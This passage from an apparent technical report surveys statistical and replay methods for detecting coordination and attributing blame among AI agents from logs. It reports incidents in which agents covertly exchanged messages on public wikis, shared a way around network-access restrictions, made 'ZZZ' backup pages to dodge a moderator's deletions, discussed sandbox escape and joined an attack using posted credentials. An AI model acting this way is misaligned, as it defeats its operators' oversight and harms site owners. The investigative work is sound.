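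It would be better to treat each message as an object too, and to count a link only when an agent acted on what it read. In the table, m1 then gives a link from the coordinator to the founder, and m2 gives one in the other direction. m3 would give no link until the transcript of agent 51757 showed that the agent had read the assignment. Wijk and colleagues did much the same when they matched the writers of messages with their readers, though they did not call the result an object-centric log.

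Without the transcripts, an analyst could still have built a partial map from the board by provisionally linking the sender and addressee of each message that named both. The investigators counted 24,778 messages that recognisably named at least one of the two, and they suspect they missed many others. But the map would have connected names rather than runs, and would not have shown whether the messages arrived.

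Process mining alone could not have identified the 700 participants, because someone or something first had to read the transcripts and decide which actions served the attack. It would have been more useful for reconstructing the tree of assignments. Once the log contained the writer, readers and time of each assignment, a program could have followed the chains from the coordinator to all 1,200 agents, and the investigators would not have had to estimate the coordinator's reach from a sample of 30.

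## How can coordination be told apart from coincidence in a log?

In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts often showed which message an agent had acted on. An investigator who has only a list of edits, logins or downloads has to infer coordination from patterns, such as two agents repeatedly working on the same page within minutes of each other. Agents with no contact can produce the same patterns.

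### Shared causes

Agents can act alike without coordinating when something else influences all of them, which statisticians call a confounder or shared cause. Office workers may act alike because they share a deadline, but copies of one AI model resemble one another far more than colleagues do, and an operator can start thousands of them at the same moment with the same instructions.

Copies of a model tend to choose similar search terms and file names, and with the same prompt they may look for the same figure on the same website. If they also start at the same time, their actions look coordinated. Suppose ten agents start at 09:00 and ten at 14:00, and each edits the same page within ten minutes of starting. Any two agents from the same batch will have edited it within ten minutes of each other, even if neither read what the other wrote. Popular pages, such as a site's front page, have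 a similar effect because they attract agents that came for unrelated reasons.

Investigators who can still run the agents can measure how often the agents' actions coincide without contact. They would start copies with the same model, prompt and schedule, give them no way to reach one another, and count the matching actions. If only the log is available, investigators must derive this baseline from the log itself.

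### Null models and permutation tests

A null model is a description of what the log would look like if the agents had not coordinated. A permutation test builds one by shuffling the names in the log:

1. Choose a number that should be unusually high or low if the agents coordinated, such as the share of neighbouring edits by different agents.
2. Calculate it for the real log.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the events, leave everything else in place, and calculate it again.
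4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

If *b* of *m* shuffled logs are at least that extreme, the p-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

A low p-value means that random labelling rarely produces such a result. It is not the probability that the agents acted independently.

Suppose agents A and B edit a page in the order A, A, B, B. Of the three pairs of neighbouring edits, only the middle one switches from one agent to the other. Two edits by each agent can occur in six orders.

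| Order | Pairs that cross agents |
|---|---|
| A, A, B, B (the real log) | 1 |
| B, B, A, A | 1 |
| A, B, B, A | 2 |
| B, A, A, B | 2 |
| A, B, A, B | 3 |
| B, A, B, A | 3 |

The log has one crossing pair, fewer than the average of two expected by chance. Two of the six possible orders have just one crossing pair, so the p-value is 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and the difference isn't significant. With only four edits, no order could be significant.

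If the analyst discards the pairs by a single agent before running the test, only the middle pair remains, and the observed share of crossing pairs is 100%, as it would be for any log with at least one crossing pair. When the analyst shuffles the names, the two middle edits belong to different agents in four of the six orders, so the shuffled share averages 67%. The log now appears to contain more crossing than chance would produce, although it contains less. In a log with thousands of pairs, hardly any shuffle would reach 100%, so this mistake would produce a very low p-value.

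The result also depends on what the shuffle preserves. In the example with two batches, swapping names between morning and afternoon agents would remove the effect of the common start time from the shuffled logs, so the real log would look unusually coordinated by comparison. Swapping names only within a batch would keep that effect in the null model. An analyst can control for other known causes the same way, but not for causes that nobody recorded.

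### The wiki incident

The analysis of a real incident discarded pairs too early. On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that AI agents were exchanging messages on DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents posted there roughly 17,000 times. Across all the sites they had found, the researchers counted about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

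The agents passed answers and sources to one another while working on web research tasks with several timed rounds. The timeline below combines SiliconANGLE's account with Willison's (2026) *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and begins to clean up |
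| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and create backup pages whose names begin with "ZZZ" |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appear on the site |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The researchers who attributed the agents to OpenAI were outside the company. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE adds that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These clues are weak because anyone can choose such a name or rent an Azure server. The visits from OpenAI's network are better evidence because the editing stopped a day later, but a single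 sequence like this could still be a coincidence.

OpenAI settled the question on 5 September, when it wrote that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developers did not intend. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised disclosure rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

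The posts themselves contain good evidence of communication. TechSpot describes one agent posting a way around a restriction on the agents' network access, and another reporting 14 minutes later that it had used the method successfully. This is much stronger evidence than two edits made 14 minutes apart, because the reply shows that the second agent received the information. Some agents also received questions that others had already answered, and could respond almost at once without doing the research.

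It is less clear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned during training which site to use. If so, training would be the shared cause of the agents' presence there, which would not show that one agent had told another about the wiki. Willison leaves the question open, and OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation when he wrote.

The same difficulty affects a possible link to the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains where the "zz" prefix in that attack came from. The agents might have picked up the habit in training. But copies of the same model could also have chosen the prefix independently, since names that begin with "z" come last in an alphabetical list. The prefix alone is therefore weak evidence that the two groups were in contact.

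Volunteers used similar clues to look for more message boards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes finds including a chemistry teacher's wiki and several text-sharing sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), one researcher had an AI agent search for the odd names and phrases the wiki agents had used. A group of volunteers had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, but much of this had no independent confirmation.

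Copies of one model often write alike, so an investigator would need to know how often they produce matching phrases without contact. The messages on the text-sharing sites are better evidence, because agents exchanged more than 100 of them about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

### A false result from 2,286,667 pairs

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested statistically for coordination using the Nightingale Collective's published data. The data contained 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages, 19,913 events such as saves and deletions, and 3,103 labelled agents.

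The test took pairs of revisions made to the same page within a limited time of each other and measured what percentage were by different agents. In the first run, the program had kept only pairs by different agents before the test began, so the real log was certain to score 100%. All 2,286,667 pairs were by different agents, and the p-value was about 0.0005. This looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination, but it was a result of the filtering.

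Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of crossing pairs exactly equaled the total. The p-value alone would not have revealed it. With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,001 ≈ 0.0005, so the figure only meant that no shuffled log had reached 100%.

This was one of four errors that Murtuza found in the first version of the analysis.

| Error | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
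| Keeping only pairs by different agents before the test | The observed share was 100% by construction | Form the pairs without looking at the agents' names |
| Giving each revision one label, from the first rule that fitted | Four kinds of behaviour had a count of zero | Allow several labels per revision |
| Removing less active agents too early, and failing to match page names and read some times correctly | No deletion could be matched to a page's revisions | Label revisions before filtering, and repair the names and times |
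| Letting a few popular pages dominate the count | Eight pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 | Leave these pages out of the pair test, but keep them in other analyses |

Popular pages have a large effect because a page with *n* revisions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of revisions. The wiki's front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, or about 2.7 million pairs before any time limit is applied. Excluding the page from the analysis would also have been wrong, because agents repeatedly vandalised it and the moderator restored it at least nine times.

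### The corrected test

For the corrected test, Murtuza excluded the eight popular pages and paired revisions of the same page that were no more than 24 hours apart. The main version included only agents with at least five revisions, but Murtuza also tried other limits.

| Minimum revisions per agent | Pairs | Pairs by different agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
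| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

The shuffled logs had even higher shares than the real log's 88.55%, so a share that high does not by itself indicate coordination. At every limit, the real log contained significantly more pairs by the same agent than chance would produce. The test was two-sided, so it checked for both unusually high and unusually low shares. Its p-value of about 0.001 was again the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

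Chance produces so much crossing because two revisions chosen at random rarely have the same author. The main version covered 6,467 revisions by 606 agents, or about 11 each. If all the agents had been equally active, only about 0.15% of random pairs would have had the same author. That is roughly 41 of the 27,162 pairs, whereas the real log had 3,110. Differences in activity would raise the expected number, but Murtuza describes the agents as nearly equal in size.

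Murtuza explains that agents often made several edits in a row while building long lists of links. This is ordinary behaviour, like a person saving a document repeatedly.

### Relay messages in the same log

Murtuza also searched the text of the revisions for signs of communication. A first search for general words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" matched only 33 revisions. The agents had their own vocabulary. The word "relay" appeared in 2,868 revisions, and many others referred to numbered rounds of the task or ended with an agent's name. A search based on this vocabulary matched 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the 13,692 in the cleaned data.

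Murtuza checked a sample of 132 of these revisions, and all of them contained at least one of the more reliable terms, such as "relay" or "confirmed". This is reassuring about the search terms, but it does not show whether another agent read each message or how many messages the search missed. The figure of 4,320 is best read as an approximate count of attempts to communicate.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the edits occur in the order A, A, B, B, and B's first edit uses an answer that A posted in its second. The agents have communicated, yet the log contains less crossing than expected by chance. The permutation test measures how mixed the agents' edits are in the sequence, whereas the search for relay messages examines what the agents wrote. Agents that mostly edit their own lists can still use some edits to help others.

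The test also could barely detect more cross-agent pairs than chance would produce. If chance alone produces a share near 99.85%, a log in which every pair crossed agents would exceed it by only 0.15 percentage points. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power with so many agents of similar size. A result that leans toward same-agent clustering is therefore weak evidence against coordination.

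The test would miss an agent that read a page and used its contents without editing it, because this leaves no revision. It would also miss contact between two agents that wrote on different pages, or whose edits were more than a day apart. It produces one figure for the whole group, so it cannot show which agents were in contact.

The agents' names are another weakness. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* describes them as self-given. If several agents used the same name, their exchanges could count as repeated edits by one agent, which would push the result in the direction Murtuza found. One agent using several names would have the opposite effect.

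### Reactions to the moderator

The moderator's deletions were another shared cause. The data explicitly linked each of 62 revisions, made by 53 agents, to the deletion it reversed. These links are good evidence that many agents restored deleted content, but they do not show that the agents agreed with each other to do so, because all of them were reacting to the same moderator.

Murtuza also compared each page's activity in the seven days before a deletion with the seven days after. Pages averaged 0.6 fewer revisions afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletions suppressed activity more often than they provoked it.

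Nearly all editing on the wiki stopped on 22 June, at the end of the busiest week, so pages deleted that week would have had less activity afterwards even if the deletions had no effect. The moderator also tended to delete pages that agents had recently edited, so the days before a deletion were bound to be busier than usual. The tiny p-value makes chance an implausible explanation for the decline in activity, but it doesn't help determine whether the deletions contributed to it. Comparing the deleted pages with similar pages that the moderator left alone over the same days would be more informative.

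### The quadratic assignment procedure

Shuffling names across individual revisions also breaks up each agent's habits. If an agent made all its edits on one page, shuffling scatters them over many pages. The real log then looks unusual compared with the shuffled one, even if no agents coordinated.

The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) preserves more of this structure. It belongs to a family of tests that goes back to Nathan Mantel's 1967 work on disease clusters. Murtuza considers it stronger than the test in the paper and recommends it for future work.

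QAP compares two relations among the same agents. For the wiki, *x*ᵢⱼ could be the number of times agent *j* edited a page soon after agent *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ could be the number of times *j* used an answer that *i* had posted. The analyst measures how closely the two tables agree, usually by their correlation, and then shuffles the agents' names in one table:

*y*′ᵢⱼ = *y*π(*i*)π(*j*)

Here π is a random reordering of the agents. The same reordering applies to the rows and the columns, so each agent's incoming and outgoing links stay together. Shuffling preserves the busy agents and tight clusters but assigns them different names. If the real tables agree more closely than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two relations are probably connected.

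In Case 1 of the example log, the map from direct succession had five links, four of which were among the six real ones. The four agents' names can be arranged on the true map in 24 ways. These arrangements share an average of 2.5 links with the map from direct succession, and four of them, including the correct one, share at least four. The p-value is therefore 4/24 ≈ 0.17, so a mostly correct map can be statistically indistinguishable from chance when a team has only four agents.

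QAP does not control for shared causes by itself. Two agents with the same task might edit the same pages and use the same answers without contact. Krackhardt extended the method in the 1980s so that analysts could hold other relations constant, such as whether two agents had the same task. This helps only if investigators know the agents' tasks. Even then, a significant result means only that the two tables agree overall, so any particular link still needs its own evidence.

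### Tests based on information theory

Other tests look for coordination in how agents' behaviour changes over time. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied them to groups of ten agents that could not exchange messages. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know the size of their group or see one another's guesses.

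The game is hard for identical agents. If all ten raise their guesses after hearing "too low", the total may overshoot, and if all ten then lower them, it may undershoot again. The group does better if the agents respond differently.

The tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

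The sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is zero if the quantities are independent. A combination of quantities can also contain information that none of them contains alone, which researchers call synergy. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and an alarm sounds if their choices differ. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict whether the alarm will sound, but knowing both is enough to determine it.

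One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's total error in a round, and *X*ₖ is the difference between agent *k*'s guess and an equal share of the target. If *S* is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up. A negative *S* does not rule out synergy, because the sum counts information shared by several agents more than once.

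Riedl used two kinds of shuffle as null models. One mixes up the agents' identities, which breaks any stable roles. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, so that every agent keeps its own rhythm but no longer lines up with the rest. The second shuffle suits investigations well because it keeps an agent's habits from being mistaken for coordination.

The experiment included 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In a third of the groups, the agents had only the rules of the game. In another third, each agent also had a persona that included details such as an age, an occupation and personality traits. The remaining agents had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

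On the measure *S*, only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% that chance should produce if the test is well calibrated. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was highly significant. This can happen if many groups show an effect that is too weak to detect in any one of them. It can also happen if the tests share a small bias that adds up when hundreds of them are combined, so the checks against bias are very important. Riedl's corrected estimates remained above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was much weaker with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02).

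The low rate for individual groups suggests that this test would often miss weak coordination in the log of a single incident.

A different measure, based on how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, separated the conditions more clearly. It was near zero when agents had only the rules or personas, but clearly positive when they were also told to think about others. Riedl attributes this mainly to agents aligning with the feedback they all received. Agents could not communicate in this game, so a positive result can arise without communication, from a common signal and similar reasoning about what others will do.

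These tests also need a comparable measurement of each agent in every round, which is more regular data than most event logs contain. The analyst must also choose a measure of the whole group and a delay over which to look for effects. Riedl mostly reduced the guesses to two levels, low and high, because finer levels would have left too few observations for each combination.

Too few rounds can make independent agents look coordinated. If two agents play two rounds and each makes one low guess and one high guess, each agent's guess can always be determined from the other's. The estimated mutual information is then one bit, even if both agents guessed at random. Riedl corrected for this kind of bias but looked mainly at pairs and triplets, and measures for such small groups can miss patterns involving more agents.

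These methods would fit the wiki poorly because agents came and went, often staying only briefly, and posted text at irregular times. An investigator could turn their activity into regular measurements, for example by counting each agent's posts per hour. But the counts for agents that started together would then rise and fall together, and this common schedule could produce a false sign of coordination in the tests.

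## Can a log show which agents jointly produced an outcome?

A log alone can rule out some agents, but showing that an agent contributed to an outcome usually requires a rerun. If the record is complete, and no chain of messages, files or other shared resources leads from an agent to the harmful action, that agent did not contribute to it. Even proven contact between two agents may have had no effect on the outcome, for instance because the receiver already had the same information from elsewhere.

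### Would the report have changed without R?

In case 1 of the example log, R sent its findings to P, and P wrote the report. Suppose the report contained a wrong figure that caused harm. Under the counterfactual test, R contributed if the figure would have been right without R.

"Without R" can mean several things. If R had never existed, P might have done the search itself or given it to another agent. A more precise test measures what R's findings contributed by removing them from P's input, keeping everything else as it was at 09:40, and having P write the report again.

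One rerun isn't enough, because runs vary. If the figure is wrong in 18 of 20 runs with the findings and in 3 of 20 without them, the findings raise the chance of the error from 0.15 to 0.90. That is good evidence that they usually contribute to the error, though P could still have made it unaided in the original run.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the test to single links. They block the messages on one link *e*, rerun the team, and calculate

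Δ*e* = *Q*(*G*) − *Q*(*G* without *e*)

where *G* is the team's communication graph and *Q* is its score on the task. They also removed between 5% and 80% of the links at random from teams that a program had designed. Most removals lowered accuracy, but a few left it unchanged or raised it. A real link can therefore contribute nothing, or make the result worse.

### When either of two agents would have been enough

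Suppose a second researcher, R2, had sent P the same wrong figure. Removing one agent at a time would then clear both researchers, as with the fifty interchangeable agents mentioned earlier. The table compares this with a case where P would have believed the figure only if both researchers reported it.

| Agents removed | Report if either source is enough | Report if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
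| None | Wrong | Wrong |
| R | Wrong | Right |
| R2 | Wrong | Right |
| R and R2 | Right | Right |

Investigators can detect redundant causes by removing agents in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. The roughly 700 participants in the Hugging Face attack form about 245,000 pairs and far more groups of three.

Another option is to divide the credit among the agents using Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the agents are added one at a time, in every possible order. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes Causal Agent Replay, a method that uses Shapley values for interacting steps and has been validated only on synthetic models. In both columns of the table, R and R2 would each get ½. These values would show that both mattered, but not whether each was sufficient or both were necessary.

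A log can help by showing which findings P had when it wrote the report. If R2's findings reached P only after P had finished the report, R2 was a backup that P never used. If both sets of findings were in P's input, the log may not show which set P relied on, unless the report cites its source.

The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. Without the agent that posted the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, the attack would probably not have happened as it did. Another agent might still have found credentials later, so the first agent could be necessary for that particular attack but not for some attack to occur.

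### Language models as judges

Most research on this problem is called failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible when a team of agents fails its task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the task in 2025 with Who&When, a set of labelled failure logs from 127 agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for the decisive step.

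*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a language model judged these logs. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. In the paper's comparison, random guessing found the right agent in 23.7% of cases and the right step in 14.4%. The judges reached 51.9% for agents, but for steps they did no better than guessing, reaching at most 13.5%, unless they were also given the correct answer to the task.

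*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a much larger test, with 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Each failed run replays the start of a successful run exactly, up to a single inserted error that marks where the failure began. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,251 of the text-based runs and on the original Who&When. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the right step.

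| Method | Who&When, automatically designed teams | Who&When, hand-built team | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast feeds the log to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from the model's internal activity rather than from its written answers.

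The 91.4% is little evidence of how well ReCast would do on a new incident. For that test, Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from *Who&When Pro*, so its training data included many errors inserted in the same way. For the test on the original Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection, and it missed the decisive step more than half the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should still treat a judge's answer as a suggestion of where to look.

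Judges also make mistakes that a better reading of the log would not prevent. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures. People had attributed 56 of them to the path between the model and the tool, such as software that altered a request on the way. A judge that read the whole log blamed the model for 97 of the 102 failures and correctly identified none of the 56. The log did not show what each component had received. In case 1, such a judge could blame C for a fault that other software introduced between C and T.

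### Changing one step and running the rest again

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, look for the decisive step by experiment:

1. Take the first step of a failed run.
2. Give a language model the run, any error messages and the correct answer, and have it propose a small correction to that step.
3. Replace the step and run everything after it again.
4. If the team now succeeds, label this step as the decisive error. Otherwise, go back to the original run and try the next step.

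In symbols, the decisive step is

*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(rerun(τ, *t*, *a*′)) = 1 }

where τ is the original run, *a*′ is the corrected action at step *t*, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An investigator could define Ω by whether the harm occurred instead, since a harmful run may have completed its task.

Zhang and colleagues labeled more than 2,000 runs using this procedure and errors inserted into successful runs. They then trained a smaller model on these runs to judge logs without reruns. Jin and colleagues list the model's reported accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for the automatically designed teams and 20.7% for the hand-built one.

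Suppose R's search in case 1 returned an outdated figure, and P copied it without checking. Correcting the search would fix the report, and so would having P check the figure. The procedure stops at the earlier step and names only R. But if the language model had proposed adding a check to P's original plan, the procedure would have stopped there and named P. The result therefore depends partly on which corrections the model proposes.

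A successful correction also doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the harm. *ReplayRCA* points out that the step where an intervention works can be the earliest cause of a failure, but doesn't have to be.

### Is the rerun a fair comparison?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to restore a saved state from the middle of a run, change only what the agent can see of its history, and let the agent continue. They also want evidence that the restored state behaves like the original, which none of the earlier methods they reviewed had measured.

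Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued from it with a fixed program in place of a language model. In the main version of the test, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. Yet five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another. The restored runs differed from the original because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

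Before changing anything, an investigator should restore the state, continue the run without edits, and compare the result with what originally happened, since it is not enough for restored copies to agree with each other. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers, in which case the investigator has to compare many edited runs with many unedited ones.

If the investigator deletes R's findings, P's input also becomes shorter, which could affect the report. It is better to replace the findings with neutral text of the same length. That text should still carry R's name, because the apparent source of a text can change how an agent treats it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

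R's findings might also have led P to change a file before writing the report. Removing the findings from P's input at 09:40 would leave that change in place and understate R's effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the findings arrived.

Researchers can change the files instead of the messages to see what agents contribute through a shared resource. ChainSWE, another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, had coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited code from earlier fixes. The study attributes 48% of the later failures to the inherited code.

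### Comparing runs that passed and failed

Ge and colleagues rerun the failed task 20 times without changing anything, and look for actions that occur mostly in the runs that fail. This is an old way of finding faults in ordinary software, known as spectrum-based fault localisation.

A language model first turns each log into entries that consist of an agent, an action and the resulting state, and merges entries that mean the same thing. The basic score for an entry is

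*K* = ½ [*f* / *F* + *f* / (*f* + *s*)]

where *f* is the number of failed runs that contain the entry, *F* is the number of failed runs, and *s* is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose that 12 of the 21 runs of case 1 fail, counting the original. R finds the outdated figure in nine of the failed runs and one of the successful ones, so *K* = ½(9/12 + 9/10) ≈ 0.83. P's assignment occurs in all 21 runs, so its score is ½(12/12 + 12/21) ≈ 0.79. R's search scores only slightly higher, even though P's assignment does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

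The full method adjusts *K* for how typical the action is of its agent and how often it recurs. At the published setting, the adjustment for repetition multiplies an action's score by about 7.6 if the action occurs twice in the failed run. This suits failures in which a team keeps retrying the same bad search, but it could mislead an investigator if one message set off the harm and another agent then repeated some ordinary action.

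The method identified the right agent in 57.6% of the 184 logs in Who&When and the right action in 29.4%. It took an average of 105 minutes per log and 248 minutes for the slowest.

The comparison needs both failed and successful runs. If every rerun fails, an essential cause looks the same as a routine step. Twenty reruns would also probably miss a rare contact. An action that occurs mostly in failed runs may be a consequence of the failure, such as an agent searching for help after something has gone wrong.

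### What an investigator would need

| Approach | What it requires | Why that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | A readable log of everything that reached each agent | Operators often keep only part of it |
| Trained model such as ReCast | Many labelled failures from similar systems | A new kind of incident has none |
| Blocking one link | A working copy of the team, and control over its messages | Agents may have used channels nobody planned |
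| Changing one step | A state to restore, the same model version, a test for the outcome and a plausible correction | The operator may have changed or withdrawn the model, and websites change |
| Comparing repeated runs | Many reruns with different outcomes | The task may be too costly or dangerous to repeat |

Anyone who reruns an attack must also use an isolated copy of the systems involved. For a group of 1,200 agents, restoring one or two at a critical moment would be more practical than restarting everything, but it would not show how the rest of the group would have reacted.

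### Benchmarks with a single culprit

Most of these benchmarks give each failure only one correct answer, so even a perfect score would not show that a method can detect joint production. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several combinations of agent and step can pass the counterfactual test, but it keeps only the earliest, as the benchmarks do. *LongRCA Bench* has the advantage of 1,140 naturally occurring failures, but it also labels each with one responsible role and one decisive step.

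Which agent gets blamed can depend more on the rule for assigning blame than on the facts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents the benchmark TraceElephant, shifts the blame to a later agent if that agent had an explicit duty to catch the mistake and missed it. The table applies three rules to the outdated figure in case 1, assuming that P had a duty to check R's findings.

| Rule | Agent named |
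|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction leads to success, with corrections to R's search and P's report | R |
| Missed check by the agent responsible for it | P |
| Every agent whose own action contributed | R and P |

Some failures have no decisive action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies customer-service tasks whose outcome is the final state of a database. It labels the first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. When there is no such change, the agent failed by leaving something undone, and the paper labels the point where it gave up. In a team, several agents may each have had a chance to do the missing work.

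A few studies from 2026 allow more than one responsible agent. *ASCon* (2026) defines the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and failure types. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a language model to list every agent for which there is reasonably strong evidence of a contribution. It leaves out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. This exception matters in an investigation because an agent that uploads stolen data on another's orders still contributes to the harm, whatever share of the blame it deserves.

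In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. It also reports that language models, when sampled several times, often produced the experts' different answers. It concludes that earlier benchmarks had marked reasonable answers as wrong, which would explain some of the low scores on Who&When.

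These labels are closer to what an investigator needs, but they do not establish joint production. If one expert blames R and another blames P, they may be offering rival explanations of the same failure. Labeling several agents as faulty also doesn't show whether the harm required all of them or whether any one would have been enough. A benchmark for joint production would have to record what happened when the agents were removed separately and together.

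### Does knowing the team's structure help?

A map of the team can show an investigator which agents were in a position to prevent a failure. In an example from *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, a team with a shared message pool was building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer requested support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The tester could read the reviewer's request in the pool, so the failure involved both the tester's irrelevant work and the review that accepted it, even though the last exchange looks fine by itself.

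MAScope's second stage uses the structure recovered by the first. A language model reads the trace and decides which of 14 failure types occurred. It also gets the team's topology, the rate of each failure type in earlier teams with that topology, and a short description of how such teams tend to fail.

The table shows Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 types, on the 851 natural traces.

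| Information given to the model | gpt-mini | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.173 | 0.372 |
| Trace and true topology, with rates and description | 0.350 | 0.399 |
| Trace and recovered topology, with rates and description | 0.346 | not reported |

The smaller model's score doubled, and errors in the recovered topology barely lowered it. The larger model gained much less, possibly because it could already infer more of the structure from the trace.

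It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the structure. Each framework in the natural traces is paired with one topology, so the failure rates for "shared message pool" may be the rates for MetaGPT. A model could use these rates to predict common faults without using information about which agents communicated with each other. On 961 other traces, which cover more frameworks and contain deliberately inserted faults, gpt-mini improved only from 0.304 to 0.321, and gpt-5.4 only from 0.320 to 0.356.

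The output also lists types of failure, such as ignored input or missing verification, without naming the agents involved. If the output lists ignored input for case 1, an investigator can use the map to find which agents sent messages to P, then rerun P's last step leaving out each sender's messages in turn.

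## What can be recovered when identities or messages are missing?

To rerun P's last step without one sender's messages, an investigator has to know who wrote each message. That information can be lost, for instance when someone pastes a finished report into an email and the operator later deletes the logs. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging anything that a reader of the log would recognise as a message.

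### When only the final text survives

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each agent's text as the agent writes it. In this method, Implicit Execution Tracing, every agent has a secret key, and a trusted auditor holds a register of all the keys.

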